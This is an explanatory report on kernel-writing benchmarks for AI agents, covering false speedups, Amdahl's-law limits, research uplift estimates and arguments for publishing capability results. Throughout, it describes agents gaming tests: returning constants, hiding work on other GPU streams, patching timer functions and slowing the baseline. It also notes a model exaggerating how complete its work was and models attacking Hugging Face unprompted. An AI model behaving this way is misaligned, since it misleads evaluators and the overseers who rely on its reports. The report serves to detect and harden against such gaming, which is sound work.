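METR's filters removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. One kind of removed task gives the same output whatever the input. For example, softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. If a task ends with the mean of a softmax, a kernel can skip the computation and return 1/n.

Other tasks had nearly constant outputs because of their inputs. One pattern subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. Random inputs from a standard normal distribution are below 2 about 98% of the time, so almost all of the output is zeros. METR also dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because the correctness test allowed an error of 0.01 and a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. Another filter removed tasks whose outputs were nearly the same along one dimension, since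 a kernel could compute one value and copy it.

The Stanford lab preferred to repair such tasks. In KernelBench v0.1, the lab moved softmax steps that came after a mean, restored missing layers, and changed sequences in which a later step canceled an earlier one. It kept some of the tasks METR had flagged because the same operations occur in real models. The lab also added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions, which makes it harder for a kernel to pass by working only on typical numbers. Some empty tasks remained in use in 2026. The study of kernel agents that tested GPT-5-mini excluded one that amounts to copying a block of memory, and Zhang and colleagues excluded three.

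Speedups over wasteful original code are harder to judge. For their September revision, Lange and colleagues combined filters modeled on METR's with a language model that looked for redundant work in the PyTorch code. Together these flagged nearly 90 of the 200 tasks in the first two levels, most of them for wasteful code. Someone who runs such code would benefit from the faster kernel, but the speedup is almost no evidence of what the same agent could do for a developer whose engineers have already removed the waste.

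### Timers that miss the work

A computer's main processor gives the GPU a list of jobs and moves on without waiting for them to finish. The GPU can process several of these lists, called streams, at once. If the timer measures only one stream and the kernel runs on another, the measured time is close to zero. METR discarded 17 solutions that used extra streams because it couldn't time them reliably, and Lin and colleagues rejected 100 for the same trick. A tester can prevent this error by making the timer wait until every stream has finished.

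Some agents change the timer. In Python, a program can replace almost any function while it runs, including the one that reads the clock. Lin and colleagues found 134 submissions, or 3.3%, that had tampered with timing functions this way. An agent can also slow down the baseline instead of speeding up its own kernel. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched the computer's memory for the original PyTorch model and made it do pointless matrix multiplications before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862x. Running the timer, the baseline and the new kernel in separate processes blocks most of this tampering.

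Very small inputs can produce a misleading speedup without any trick, because startup time dominates the measurement. KernelBench's original test of ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, ran for 13 microseconds. Version 0.1 enlarged the input, and the test now runs for about 7 milliseconds.

### Comparing a claim with the chip's peak speed

A reader can rule out some claims without running anything, by comparing them with the chip's limit (the larger of the task's minimum arithmetic and memory times). The Stanford lab works through an example for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100:

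- Arithmetic: 2 × 4,096³ is about 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion operations per second, they take about 0.14 ms.
- Memory: reading two matrices and writing one moves about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes about 0.03 ms.

No kernel that does the full multiplication can finish in less than 0.14 ms. The largest believable speedup is therefore the baseline's time divided by 0.14 ms. If PyTorch takes 0.2 ms, that limit is about 1.4x, so a claimed speedup of 1.3x is plausible but 5x is not.

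Sakana's largest claimed speedup, 381x for instance normalization, could easily have been questioned in this way. The operation has to read every input and write every output, so memory bandwidth sets a minimum running time. The claim could be true only if PyTorch's version took at least 381 times that minimum, which would be astonishing for such a common operation. Anyone who knew the input size and PyTorch's running time could have checked this in a few minutes.

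However, this test catches only the most extreme claims. Most of the false kernels in the study of GPT-5-mini and larger models in its family were slower than the chip's limit, so a detector based on the limit alone rarely flagged them. The test can also raise false alarms, because a kernel with a better algorithm can legitimately beat the limit, as several did in D2K-Bench. A time below the limit is therefore a reason to read the code before deciding whether the result is false.

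### Harder tests in 2026

False speedups are common enough to change published averages. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 6.4%, had computed in lower precision than the task allowed and converted the answer back. In the kernel-agent study, GPT-5.2's best configuration had an average speedup of 2.85 after filtering, compared with 5.34 without any filtering.

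More capable models can be more likely to exploit flaws in the correctness test. GPT-5.2 often passed it by returning constants or stored answers, which the weaker models in the same study rarely did. Once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it. Such shortcuts can make a comparison between models unfair as well as inaccurate. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that loopholes in effect penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions. It counts a solution as cheating if the solution goes against what the evaluator wanted to measure, even if the model broke no stated rule.

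Telling the agent not to cheat helps only a little. When the kernel-agent team added such instructions to GPT-5-mini's prompt, library-only attempts in one configuration fell from 345 to 51, but attempts at other kinds of cheating rose from 50 to 95. Stricter tests work better. After Zhang and colleagues corrected the baseline and added hidden correctness tests, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. They then had two language models review the code of each one and confirmed only six remaining hacks, or 1.3%.

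Zhong and colleagues studied how easily agents can fool tests in general. They took 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and asked three leading models to pass each task's test without doing the task. The models couldn't see the tests' code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. One task, for example, was to install a virtual display with three screen sizes. An agent could pass by replacing the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected text.

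The 16% figure is the share of tests that models could fool when researchers told them to cheat. It doesn't measure how often agents fool tests unprompted, and none of the benchmarks is about writing kernels, so it can't be used to estimate how many kernel speedups are false. The same team's experiment on KernelBench is more relevant, and its results are worse. All 100 single-operation tasks share one scoring program, so a single exploit can work on every task. When told to cheat on a matrix multiplication task, Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained a fake speedup of at least 12x in 76% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 61%. A large speedup on the unmodified test is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement until somebody has looked at the kernel.

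Zhong and colleagues used two language-model agents to repair the test. One looked for ways to cheat, and the other changed the scoring program to block each exploit the first agent found. After eight rounds, neither Gemini nor Opus could cheat successfully, even with hints from 15 exploits other teams had published. Without the repairs, Gemini's attacks with hints had succeeded 62% of the time. But the first agent was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended after 14 rounds, so there were probably more to find.

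The repairs also made the test too strict. They blocked the standard PyTorch function for loading a custom kernel, and the final version of the test rejected every honest solution. The team had been checking that honest work could still pass by running a reference solution, but that solution never called the function. After an agent loosened the restrictions, the test accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and still blocked all the attacks. Excess strictness also makes a capability result wrong, because agents look less capable than they are.

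Kernels can also be tested in the software where people would use them. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in a real framework for running language models, then measures the whole model's accuracy and how quickly it produces text. The measurement programs run in separate processes, where the kernel cannot access them. A kernel that does nothing would lower the model's accuracy, and work hidden on another stream would still delay its output. This takes more effort than timing a kernel alone, but the measured speedup is closer to what a developer would gain.

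### Checking results when the author withholds the code

Outsiders found Sakana's error within days because Sakana had published the kernels. Main_horse needed only a kernel, the PyTorch code and a GPU to check the result. If Sakana had published only its numbers, readers could have called the largest ones implausible but could not have shown what had gone wrong. An author who withholds kernels to avoid speeding up other developers also prevents this kind of check.

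The archive was still useful after the correction. In March 2026, it was still the only large public collection of its kind with H100 timings, and the kernel-agent team downloaded it to compare Sakana's results with its own. The team had a language model screen the fastest kernels for cheating. Anyone who had trained a model on the archive without such screening would have included false kernels as examples of good work.

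Authors can publish the kernels an agent wrote without publishing the agent. In 2025, METR released its best kernels and its filtered tasks but withheld the agent's code, citing "proliferation concerns". Readers can check the speed and correctness of every kernel METR released, but they have to trust its account of how the agent produced them, including the cost and the number of attempts (up to 300 per task). This matters little for a claim about speed, but it leaves readers unable to check a claim that the agent works cheaply or without human help.

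Full records of the agent's work would fill that gap. The developer of an independent kernel benchmark says on Manifund, a charitable funding site, that they publish the complete transcript of every run and list a result only after it passes an audit for reward hacking. The audits have disqualified several impressive-looking results. But a transcript also shows other developers which ideas worked, so publishing it reveals part of what an author who withholds the agent is trying to protect.

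Private replication is a possible substitute. The author gives the kernels, and perhaps the agent, to an outside tester who agrees to keep them confidential and publishes only a verdict. The tester should use their own scoring program, since Sakana's kernels had passed Sakana's own program. The main weakness is that one tester notices fewer problems than a crowd does. The Stanford lab thanks teams from at least six organizations for exposing problems in KernelBench, and an outside kernel expert, Tri Dao, noticed that many of the tasks were too small. Zhong and colleagues also checked their repairs against exploits from public reports. If all verification were private, each tester would have to rediscover the same tricks.

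A tester who can't examine everything can take a random sample. If a share f of the kernels is false and the tester can recognize a false kernel, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 14.5% of kernels are false, the share that Lin and colleagues rejected, a random sample of 20 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false kernel. If 1.3% are false, the share that Zhang and colleagues found after stricter tests, the chance falls to about 23%. A few false kernels can still dominate an average if their speedups are huge, so the tester should examine the largest speedups as well as the random sample. The tester must also choose the sample, because an author could unintentionally leave out doubtful cases.

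The author could also publish the scoring program and keep all the kernels private. Outsiders could then look for exploitable flaws in the test, which is much easier with access to the code. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, agents without access never found the trick of slowing down the baseline in 49 attempts, while agents that could read the code used it successfully twice. But readers who knew of a flaw still wouldn't know whether the author's agent had exploited it, and the scoring program would be useful to anyone who wants to train a kernel-writing model.

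An author gives up more by publishing kernels that are widely useful. When Lange and colleagues tried their optimized kernels on new input sizes, those for layer normalization and a small linear layer performed worse, but one for part of an image model kept its advantage. Releasing kernels that work well at only one input size lets outsiders check the claim fully and gives other developers little code they can use directly, although they could still train models on it. It is much harder to reconcile verification with withholding when a kernel speeds up a current model on current chips, because outsiders have the most reason to check such a claim and other developers have the most to gain from the code.

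## From faster code to faster AI research

A kernel that really is five times as fast as the old one may shorten a training run by only a few percent, because it speeds up just one of the run's many operations. AI research also requires people to decide what to try, and they need data and spare chips to try it. A large kernel speedup can therefore lead to only a small gain in AI progress, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how small.

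### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and spends 20 of them in one kernel. A new kernel does the same work five times as fast, so that part now takes 4 seconds. The other 80 seconds don't change, so the program now takes 84 seconds, a speedup of 1.19 times.

To get the general rule, set the old running time to 1. Let f be the share of that time the kernel took and s the kernel's speedup. The rest of the program still takes 1 − f, and the kernel now takes f/s, so:

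speedup of the whole program = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. However large s becomes, the whole program can't become more than 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 1.25 times in the example. Raising the kernel's speedup from 5 to 50 would save only another 3.6 seconds.

An agent that can improve many kernels a little may therefore be worth more than one that improves a single kernel a lot. Suppose matrix multiplication and attention, which NVIDIA says account for more than 90% of computation, also took 90% of the running time. Making both 1.23 times as fast would make the whole model 1.20 times as fast. The same speedup on a kernel that takes 5% of the running time would make the model 1.01 times as fast.

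### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

The second case is close to a real one. In its announcement of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the system had sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel by 23%, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, by 1%. AlphaEvolve changed the rule for dividing a large multiplication into blocks that suit the chip. The arithmetic stayed the same, so the new rule couldn't make the answers wrong. The 23% is the average speedup over a rule that Google's experts had designed, across the input sizes that came up in practice.

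By Amdahl's law, speeding up this kernel by a factor of s saves a share f × (1 − 1/s) of the training time, where f is the share the kernel originally took. With s = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, f is 5.3%. If "23%" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, f is 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even eliminating its running time would have saved only about 5%.

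AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Because this gain applies to all of the company's computing, it has about as much effect as a 23% gain on a small part of it. Google DeepMind also reported a speedup of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel. That would save about 2.5% of a model's running time if the kernel took up 10% of that time, and about 10% if it took up 40%.

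Some outside users have seen far larger gains on whole jobs. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, trained and ran its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the code that AlphaEvolve changed must have taken up at least half of the original running time in Klarna's case and three quarters in Schrödinger's. Klarna's model also got better, so it may not do quite the same computation as before. Google's own code probably had less waste left to remove than either customer's.

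AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. Google DeepMind said that work on a kernel went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, a much larger change than 1%. In 2025, though, such improvements still took months to contribute to a better version of AlphaEvolve.

### When a faster kernel pays for itself

Optimization costs money, and a user with a short job may never earn it back. Suppose an agent charges C dollars to optimize a program and a chip costs p dollars an hour. A job that takes T hours with the old code costs pT. With a speedup of s, the same job costs C + pT/s, including the agent's fee. The two costs are equal when:

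T = C ÷ (p × (1 − 1/s))

If the fee is $24, a chip costs $2 an hour and the speedup is 1.81, the average that METR's agent achieved in 2025, then work that used to take an hour costs about 90 cents less. The savings cover the fee after about 27 hours' worth of such work. METR reported the same break-even time for kernels that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for an H100.

This mostly helps people with small budgets. A student with a 150-hour job would pay $300 without the agent and about $190 with it. METR says human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel. At $5,000, a job would have to run for about 5,600 hours, or nearly eight months on one chip, to break even, so hiring an expert would make no sense for the student.

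A company with 10,000 chips uses 5,600 chip-hours in 34 minutes. It can easily afford experts, and METR estimated that the leading laboratories spend about five engineer-years optimizing each model design for use. The agent's fee matters much less to such a company than whether the agent can beat code that experts have already tuned. METR's 2025 agents could not even adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints, but GPT-6 Astra's 15% lead over expert kernels in October 2026 suggests that large developers can now gain something too.

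The 27-hour figure applies if the optimized code accounts for all of the job's running time. If that code accounts for only half, the saving per hour halves and the break-even time doubles to 54 hours. METR's speedups were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts per task, so more attempts would probably be worth paying for on a job of several thousand hours.

### From chip time to researcher time

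Kernels are a small part of the code that AI researchers write. Agents now also write much of the rest, so their largest effect may be on how much each researcher gets done. The gain in a person's or team's output from using AI, called uplift, is harder to measure than a kernel's running time because nobody can repeat the same month of work without AI for comparison.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer researchers' uplift from the amount of code they produce. The starting point was a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, since researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to each other. Kwa used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to combine the two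 kinds of work:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same and the amount of code rises eightfold, the uplift U is:

U = 8^β

Kwa took β to be a half, roughly the median answer from people Kwa had asked, which gives an uplift of 2.83. The result depends heavily on β. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift is 2, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3.

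The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that researchers can, to some extent, substitute code for other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is 1, the model reduces to the Cobb-Douglas formula, and higher values mean easier substitution. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive and researchers divide their time as well as possible, then:

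U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, with coding in place of the kernel. Researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their output and their code, because each piece of research would need as much code as before. An eightfold rise in code would then be impossible, so if the new lines are comparable to the old ones, researchers must have moved toward ways of working that use more code.

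For other values of σ, Kwa worked backward from the eightfold rise to the value of g that would explain it:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. When substitution is difficult, researchers spend little of their time coding, so coding must have become much faster to explain the eightfold rise in code. When substitution is easy, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough. Kwa considered the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code.

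This stability is partly luck, because it is greatest when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to 8. If code output had risen a hundredfold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.8 at σ = 0.5 and 26 at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less useful if code output keeps growing quickly.

Kwa's larger worry was that a line of code in 2026 may accomplish less than a line in 2023, because AI systems may write more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers produced an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a wide margin of error (1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves about 4.4, which lowers the uplift to around 2.

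People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include making a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. AI may also help less with the code that matters most. Kwa modeled this by assuming that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than routine code, and got uplifts of 2.33 to 2.66.

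The uplift could also be higher, because the basic model assumes that AI makes only coding more productive. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed.

### What AI users report about their own productivity

The other common way to measure uplift is to ask people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become). The two can differ widely. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the project may not have needed a dashboard.

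The median answer for speed was 3x. For value, it was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3x as valuable in March 2025 and expected this to reach 2.5x by March 2027.

METR had several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could find public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Its own staff gave lower answers than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about METR's trial in early 2025. The developers in that trial believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed,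 though AI tools have improved greatly since then, so it is little guide to the size of the error in 2026.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. The newsletter *The Memo* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests. In a survey answered by fewer than 20 people, estimates of the increase in productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or 2x. Two months later, about 130 people answered a Slack poll about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the average was about 4x. By October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of the company's best internal model reported an average of about 12x.

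In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said that the survey of Opus 4.6 users provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also called the 12x answers in later polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

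METR advised AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and preferably to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. This would reduce a problem with both line counts and self-reports, which count in full the work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

### Kernel tasks as a warning sign

Developers also test directly whether a model can do AI research, and writing fast kernels has been one of the standard tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists it with five others, including training a language model, forecasting time series and writing a compiler. Anthropic expressed the pass marks as the time a skilled human would need to get the same result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports that the model passed two of the three tasks with pass marks above 40 hours.

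Such a test is useful mainly while models fail it. A model that can't do a well-defined task that takes an expert a week is very unlikely to be able to replace a research team, but a model that passes might not be able to either, because most research is less well defined. Anthropic could therefore take reassurance from low scores on the kernel task, but a high score meant only that the company needed a harder test.

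By early 2026 the scores were high. *The Memo* quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped rule out dangerous levels of autonomy. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a set of notes on the system cards, reports speedups on the hard kernel task of 190x for Opus 4.6 and 399x for Mythos Preview. The companion notes, *Claude Mythos Preview*, report that Mythos Preview saturated every task of this kind, with a 52x speedup on the language model training task. Mythos 5 raised that to 69.61x, according to Data Science Dojo's *claude fable 5*.

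These speedups are far larger than AlphaEvolve's 23%, but the results aren't directly comparable because AlphaEvolve started from code that experts had tuned. They would also make little difference to a real training run. If a kernel takes 5% of the running time, a 190x speedup saves 4.97% of the total and a 399x speedup saves 4.99%. The rise from 190x to 399x is evidence of greater skill at programming chips, but it gives almost no reason to think a developer's models would train faster.

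Anthropic has since stopped running the tests, explaining in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It now relies more on other evidence to judge whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. In practice, the company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

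One of the replacements is CoBench, which uses problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the problem was solved, and has to find the root cause. Another model compares its answer with the engineers'. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. CoBench resembles research work more closely than a kernel task does, but finding the cause of a known problem is easier to grade than deciding which problem to work on.

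Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, and said the same of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company had estimated its acceleration at 1.88x, with a margin of error that extended well past 2. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and it based the decision on what it expected from future models. Mythos 5.2 had also nearly saturated one of Anthropic's internal tests of long tasks, on which earlier models had solved between half and three quarters of the problems.

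### Compute, data and judgment

Researchers who get 2.8 times as much done can plan 2.8 times as many experiments, but they have no more chips to run them on. Kwa estimated the effect of this limit with a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speedup of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast. To double its pace, a company would need an uplift of about 3.5. The formula can also help check the polls. A true uplift of 12x would make research almost four times as fast, whereas METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Either the employees' answers were much too high, or extra labor matters less than the formula assumes.

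Faster kernels work like extra chips, so their effect appears in the second term. If AlphaEvolve's 1% saving applied to all of a company's computing, research would go about 0.45% faster. Oliaro and colleagues' best speedup from agents' kernels in complete models was 1.25x, which would make research about 11% faster if it applied to every experiment. Kwa put the growth of compute at threefold a year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals three or four days of growth, and a 1.25x speedup equals about two and a half months. These estimates leave out the engineers' time that agents save, which belongs in the first term.

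The exponents are guesses and could change as AI improves. Greenblatt's own forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Some kinds of research also need much more compute per answer than others. An agent can test a kernel in milliseconds and try again hundreds of times. But a team may have to train a large model to find out whether a new mixture of training data makes it better, because results from small models don't always carry over. An agent that writes the code for this experiment in a minute still has to wait for the result and gets few chances to learn from its mistakes.

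METR found the same pattern when it tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. The model did very well on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which gives a clear score after every attempt. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on an open-ended research project and on a test of judging conceptual arguments. METR suspected that much of AI research depends on foresight and on judging which ideas are worth trying, and it doubted that the model could reliably automate projects lasting several weeks.

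Anthropic's staff noticed related weaknesses in daily use. Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and kept repeating actions that weren't working. In kernel writing, a correctness test and a timer catch most such errors immediately, but in other research a person has to notice them, and the time this takes reduces the uplift.

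It is unclear how long these limits will last. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign in its investigation of Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. But METR had no confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

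## The arguments for sharing capability results and for withholding them

### METR's release decision in 2025

In February 2025 METR had an agent that could speed up AI code, and it had to decide how much of the project to publish. METR released its results, its filtered tasks and its agents' best kernels, but kept the agent's source code private. In a short impact statement, it granted that publishing the results might speed up AI progress and argued that the benefits outweighed this risk. The argument has four premises:

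- Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, were already far ahead of METR's agent.
- Most of the gain would go to independent researchers and open-source developers.
- That gain was small, and slightly better open-source models are good for the world on balance.
- Policymakers and the public make better decisions when they know what AI agents can do.

METR had reasonable evidence that frontier developers were ahead of it. Its project took about four engineer-weeks, while METR thought a leading laboratory spent about five engineer-years on each model design. Employees of several frontier developers also told METR privately that its work was far from improving on theirs. Outsiders couldn't check this, because even companies that released their models' weights, such as Meta and DeepSeek, did not release the kernels that ran them. A company with better kernels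 could still have learned from the study that an agent can write decent ones for a few tens of dollars.

The same evidence would be weaker today. METR relied partly on its agents' inability to improve on the best open-source kernels written by human experts, but GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the expert kernels in D2K-Bench. An outside evaluator could still argue that the model's developer had the model first and could afford to run it for longer.

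A frontier developer that publishes results that put it ahead can't use this premise. If a company's agent writes better kernels than anyone else's, its closest rivals are behind on kernels and have plenty of chips to run them on, so they would gain more from a release than any independent researcher would. To justify publishing, the company would have to argue that public knowledge is valuable or that its rivals would soon have caught up anyway.

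The low cost of METR's agent fits the premise that independent researchers would gain most, since the agent paid for itself on jobs far too small to justify hiring a kernel engineer. But frontier developers also use research done elsewhere. FlashAttention came out of a university group, and Google later used AlphaEvolve to speed up a version of it. If cheap kernels help a student test a new kind of attention, the largest companies can read the resulting paper too.

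METR claimed that the gain was small and that it was partly good, and these claims support publication in different ways. If better open-source models are good for the world, a larger gain would have been better. The small size matters only to readers who think such models are harmful, and METR gave them no argument for changing their minds. The claim about size is better supported, since many competent teams could have done the same work in a month.

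The premise about public knowledge fits what METR chose to publish. The original KernelBench results suggested that language models sped up code less than PyTorch's automatic optimizer did, and METR's agent showed that the models could do considerably better. The underestimate mattered because companies' safety policies and some proposed laws depend on whether AI can automate AI research. To correct it, policymakers need the new figure and some reason to trust it, but they don't need the agent's code.

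Withholding the code probably protected little. According to METR's description, the agent makes eight attempts in parallel. Whenever one finishes, the agent starts another from an earlier attempt or the original code, chosen based on their speedups. A good programmer could rebuild much of the agent from this, as codelion did with AlphaEvolve. METR itself thought even the full source code was unlikely to speed up frontier developers directly.

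### Christiano's argument for sharing

METR referred readers to a similar argument made in 2023 by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped set up ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. He argued that sharing information about what existing AI systems, especially language-model agents, can do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it attracts more investment to the field. This information included test tasks, results and frank descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses. It also included details of agent design that might slightly improve on the state of the art, where these were hard to separate from the results.

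This went further than ARC Evals did at the time. It had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or details of its agents, but Christiano thought it should eventually be much more open.

Christiano gives two independent arguments for sharing capability results. The first is that understanding AI capabilities is valuable. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on precautions. For example, a company that underestimates the harm a thief could do with a model's weights may not guard them well enough. Even a cautious developer can fail by wrongly assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also react to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and without it they may not act until there is a disaster. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was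 that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

He thought this drawback was small, partly because people who want to build AI quickly were already pushing hard enough that more enthusiasm would add little. He also thought they learn less from published tests than outsiders do, because they work with the models every day. METR's study is a partial counterexample, because it showed that even the specialists who built KernelBench had gotten the models to do only a small part of what they were capable of.

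The other argument for sharing capability results is that speeding up language-model agents is neutral or perhaps good. Christiano was referring to agents that break a task into steps a person can follow and pass on the results in readable text. If these agents improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with weaker underlying models, and people can check the work at each step.

Christiano also argued that rapid progress on agents now would leave less room for rapid progress later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on agents, so easy improvements were piling up for whoever invested next. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, once those improvements had run out. He also guessed that a day of preparation later, when AI is more powerful, is worth about twice as much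 as a day now. If r is the number of days returned and v is the relative value of a later day, then:

net value = r × v − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the result is zero. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to 0.8, so this calculation only weakly supports "neutral". The rest of the support comes from the claim that readable agents are safer.

This argument applies to METR's kernel agent, because the agent is a scaffold around existing models, but not to the kernels it writes. Those kernels make it cheaper to train any model, including one whose reasoning nobody can follow.

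### Whether agents have stayed readable

A critic of the post agreed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall but rejected the claim about agents. The critic expected developers to train agents end to end, letting a model attempt whole tasks in a complicated environment and reinforcing whatever works. This kind of training doesn't particularly favor readable steps. Another reader added that once agents became commercially useful, companies would improve them by any method that worked, even if it made them harder to understand.

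Christiano answered that he was defending better scaffolds, which do little to help anyone train agents end to end. He predicted that reasoning in writing and using tools would give models a growing advantage over answering immediately. He also predicted that even models trained end to end would keep using steps that a person could follow, at least on the surface.

Both sides were partly right. Developers did turn to training on whole tasks. CUDA Agent, for example, learned to write kernels from the measured speed of its own attempts. But models also kept writing out their reasoning, because they can do only a limited amount of computation before they have to write something down. On a hard problem, a model writes down intermediate results, called its chain of thought, and reads them back. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) credits this technique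 with most of the advances in reasoning over the previous two years.

People can also read the notes. OpenAI said in 2025 that monitoring them had helped it catch misbehavior while training a new model. In July 2026, several of its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

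Christiano was too optimistic about reward hacking. He thought that agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, because a person would approve of each step they took. But an agent that writes kernels tries to maximize a number instead. In February 2025, Sakana's agent was already exploiting its test, though it still failed to match PyTorch on a quarter of the tasks.

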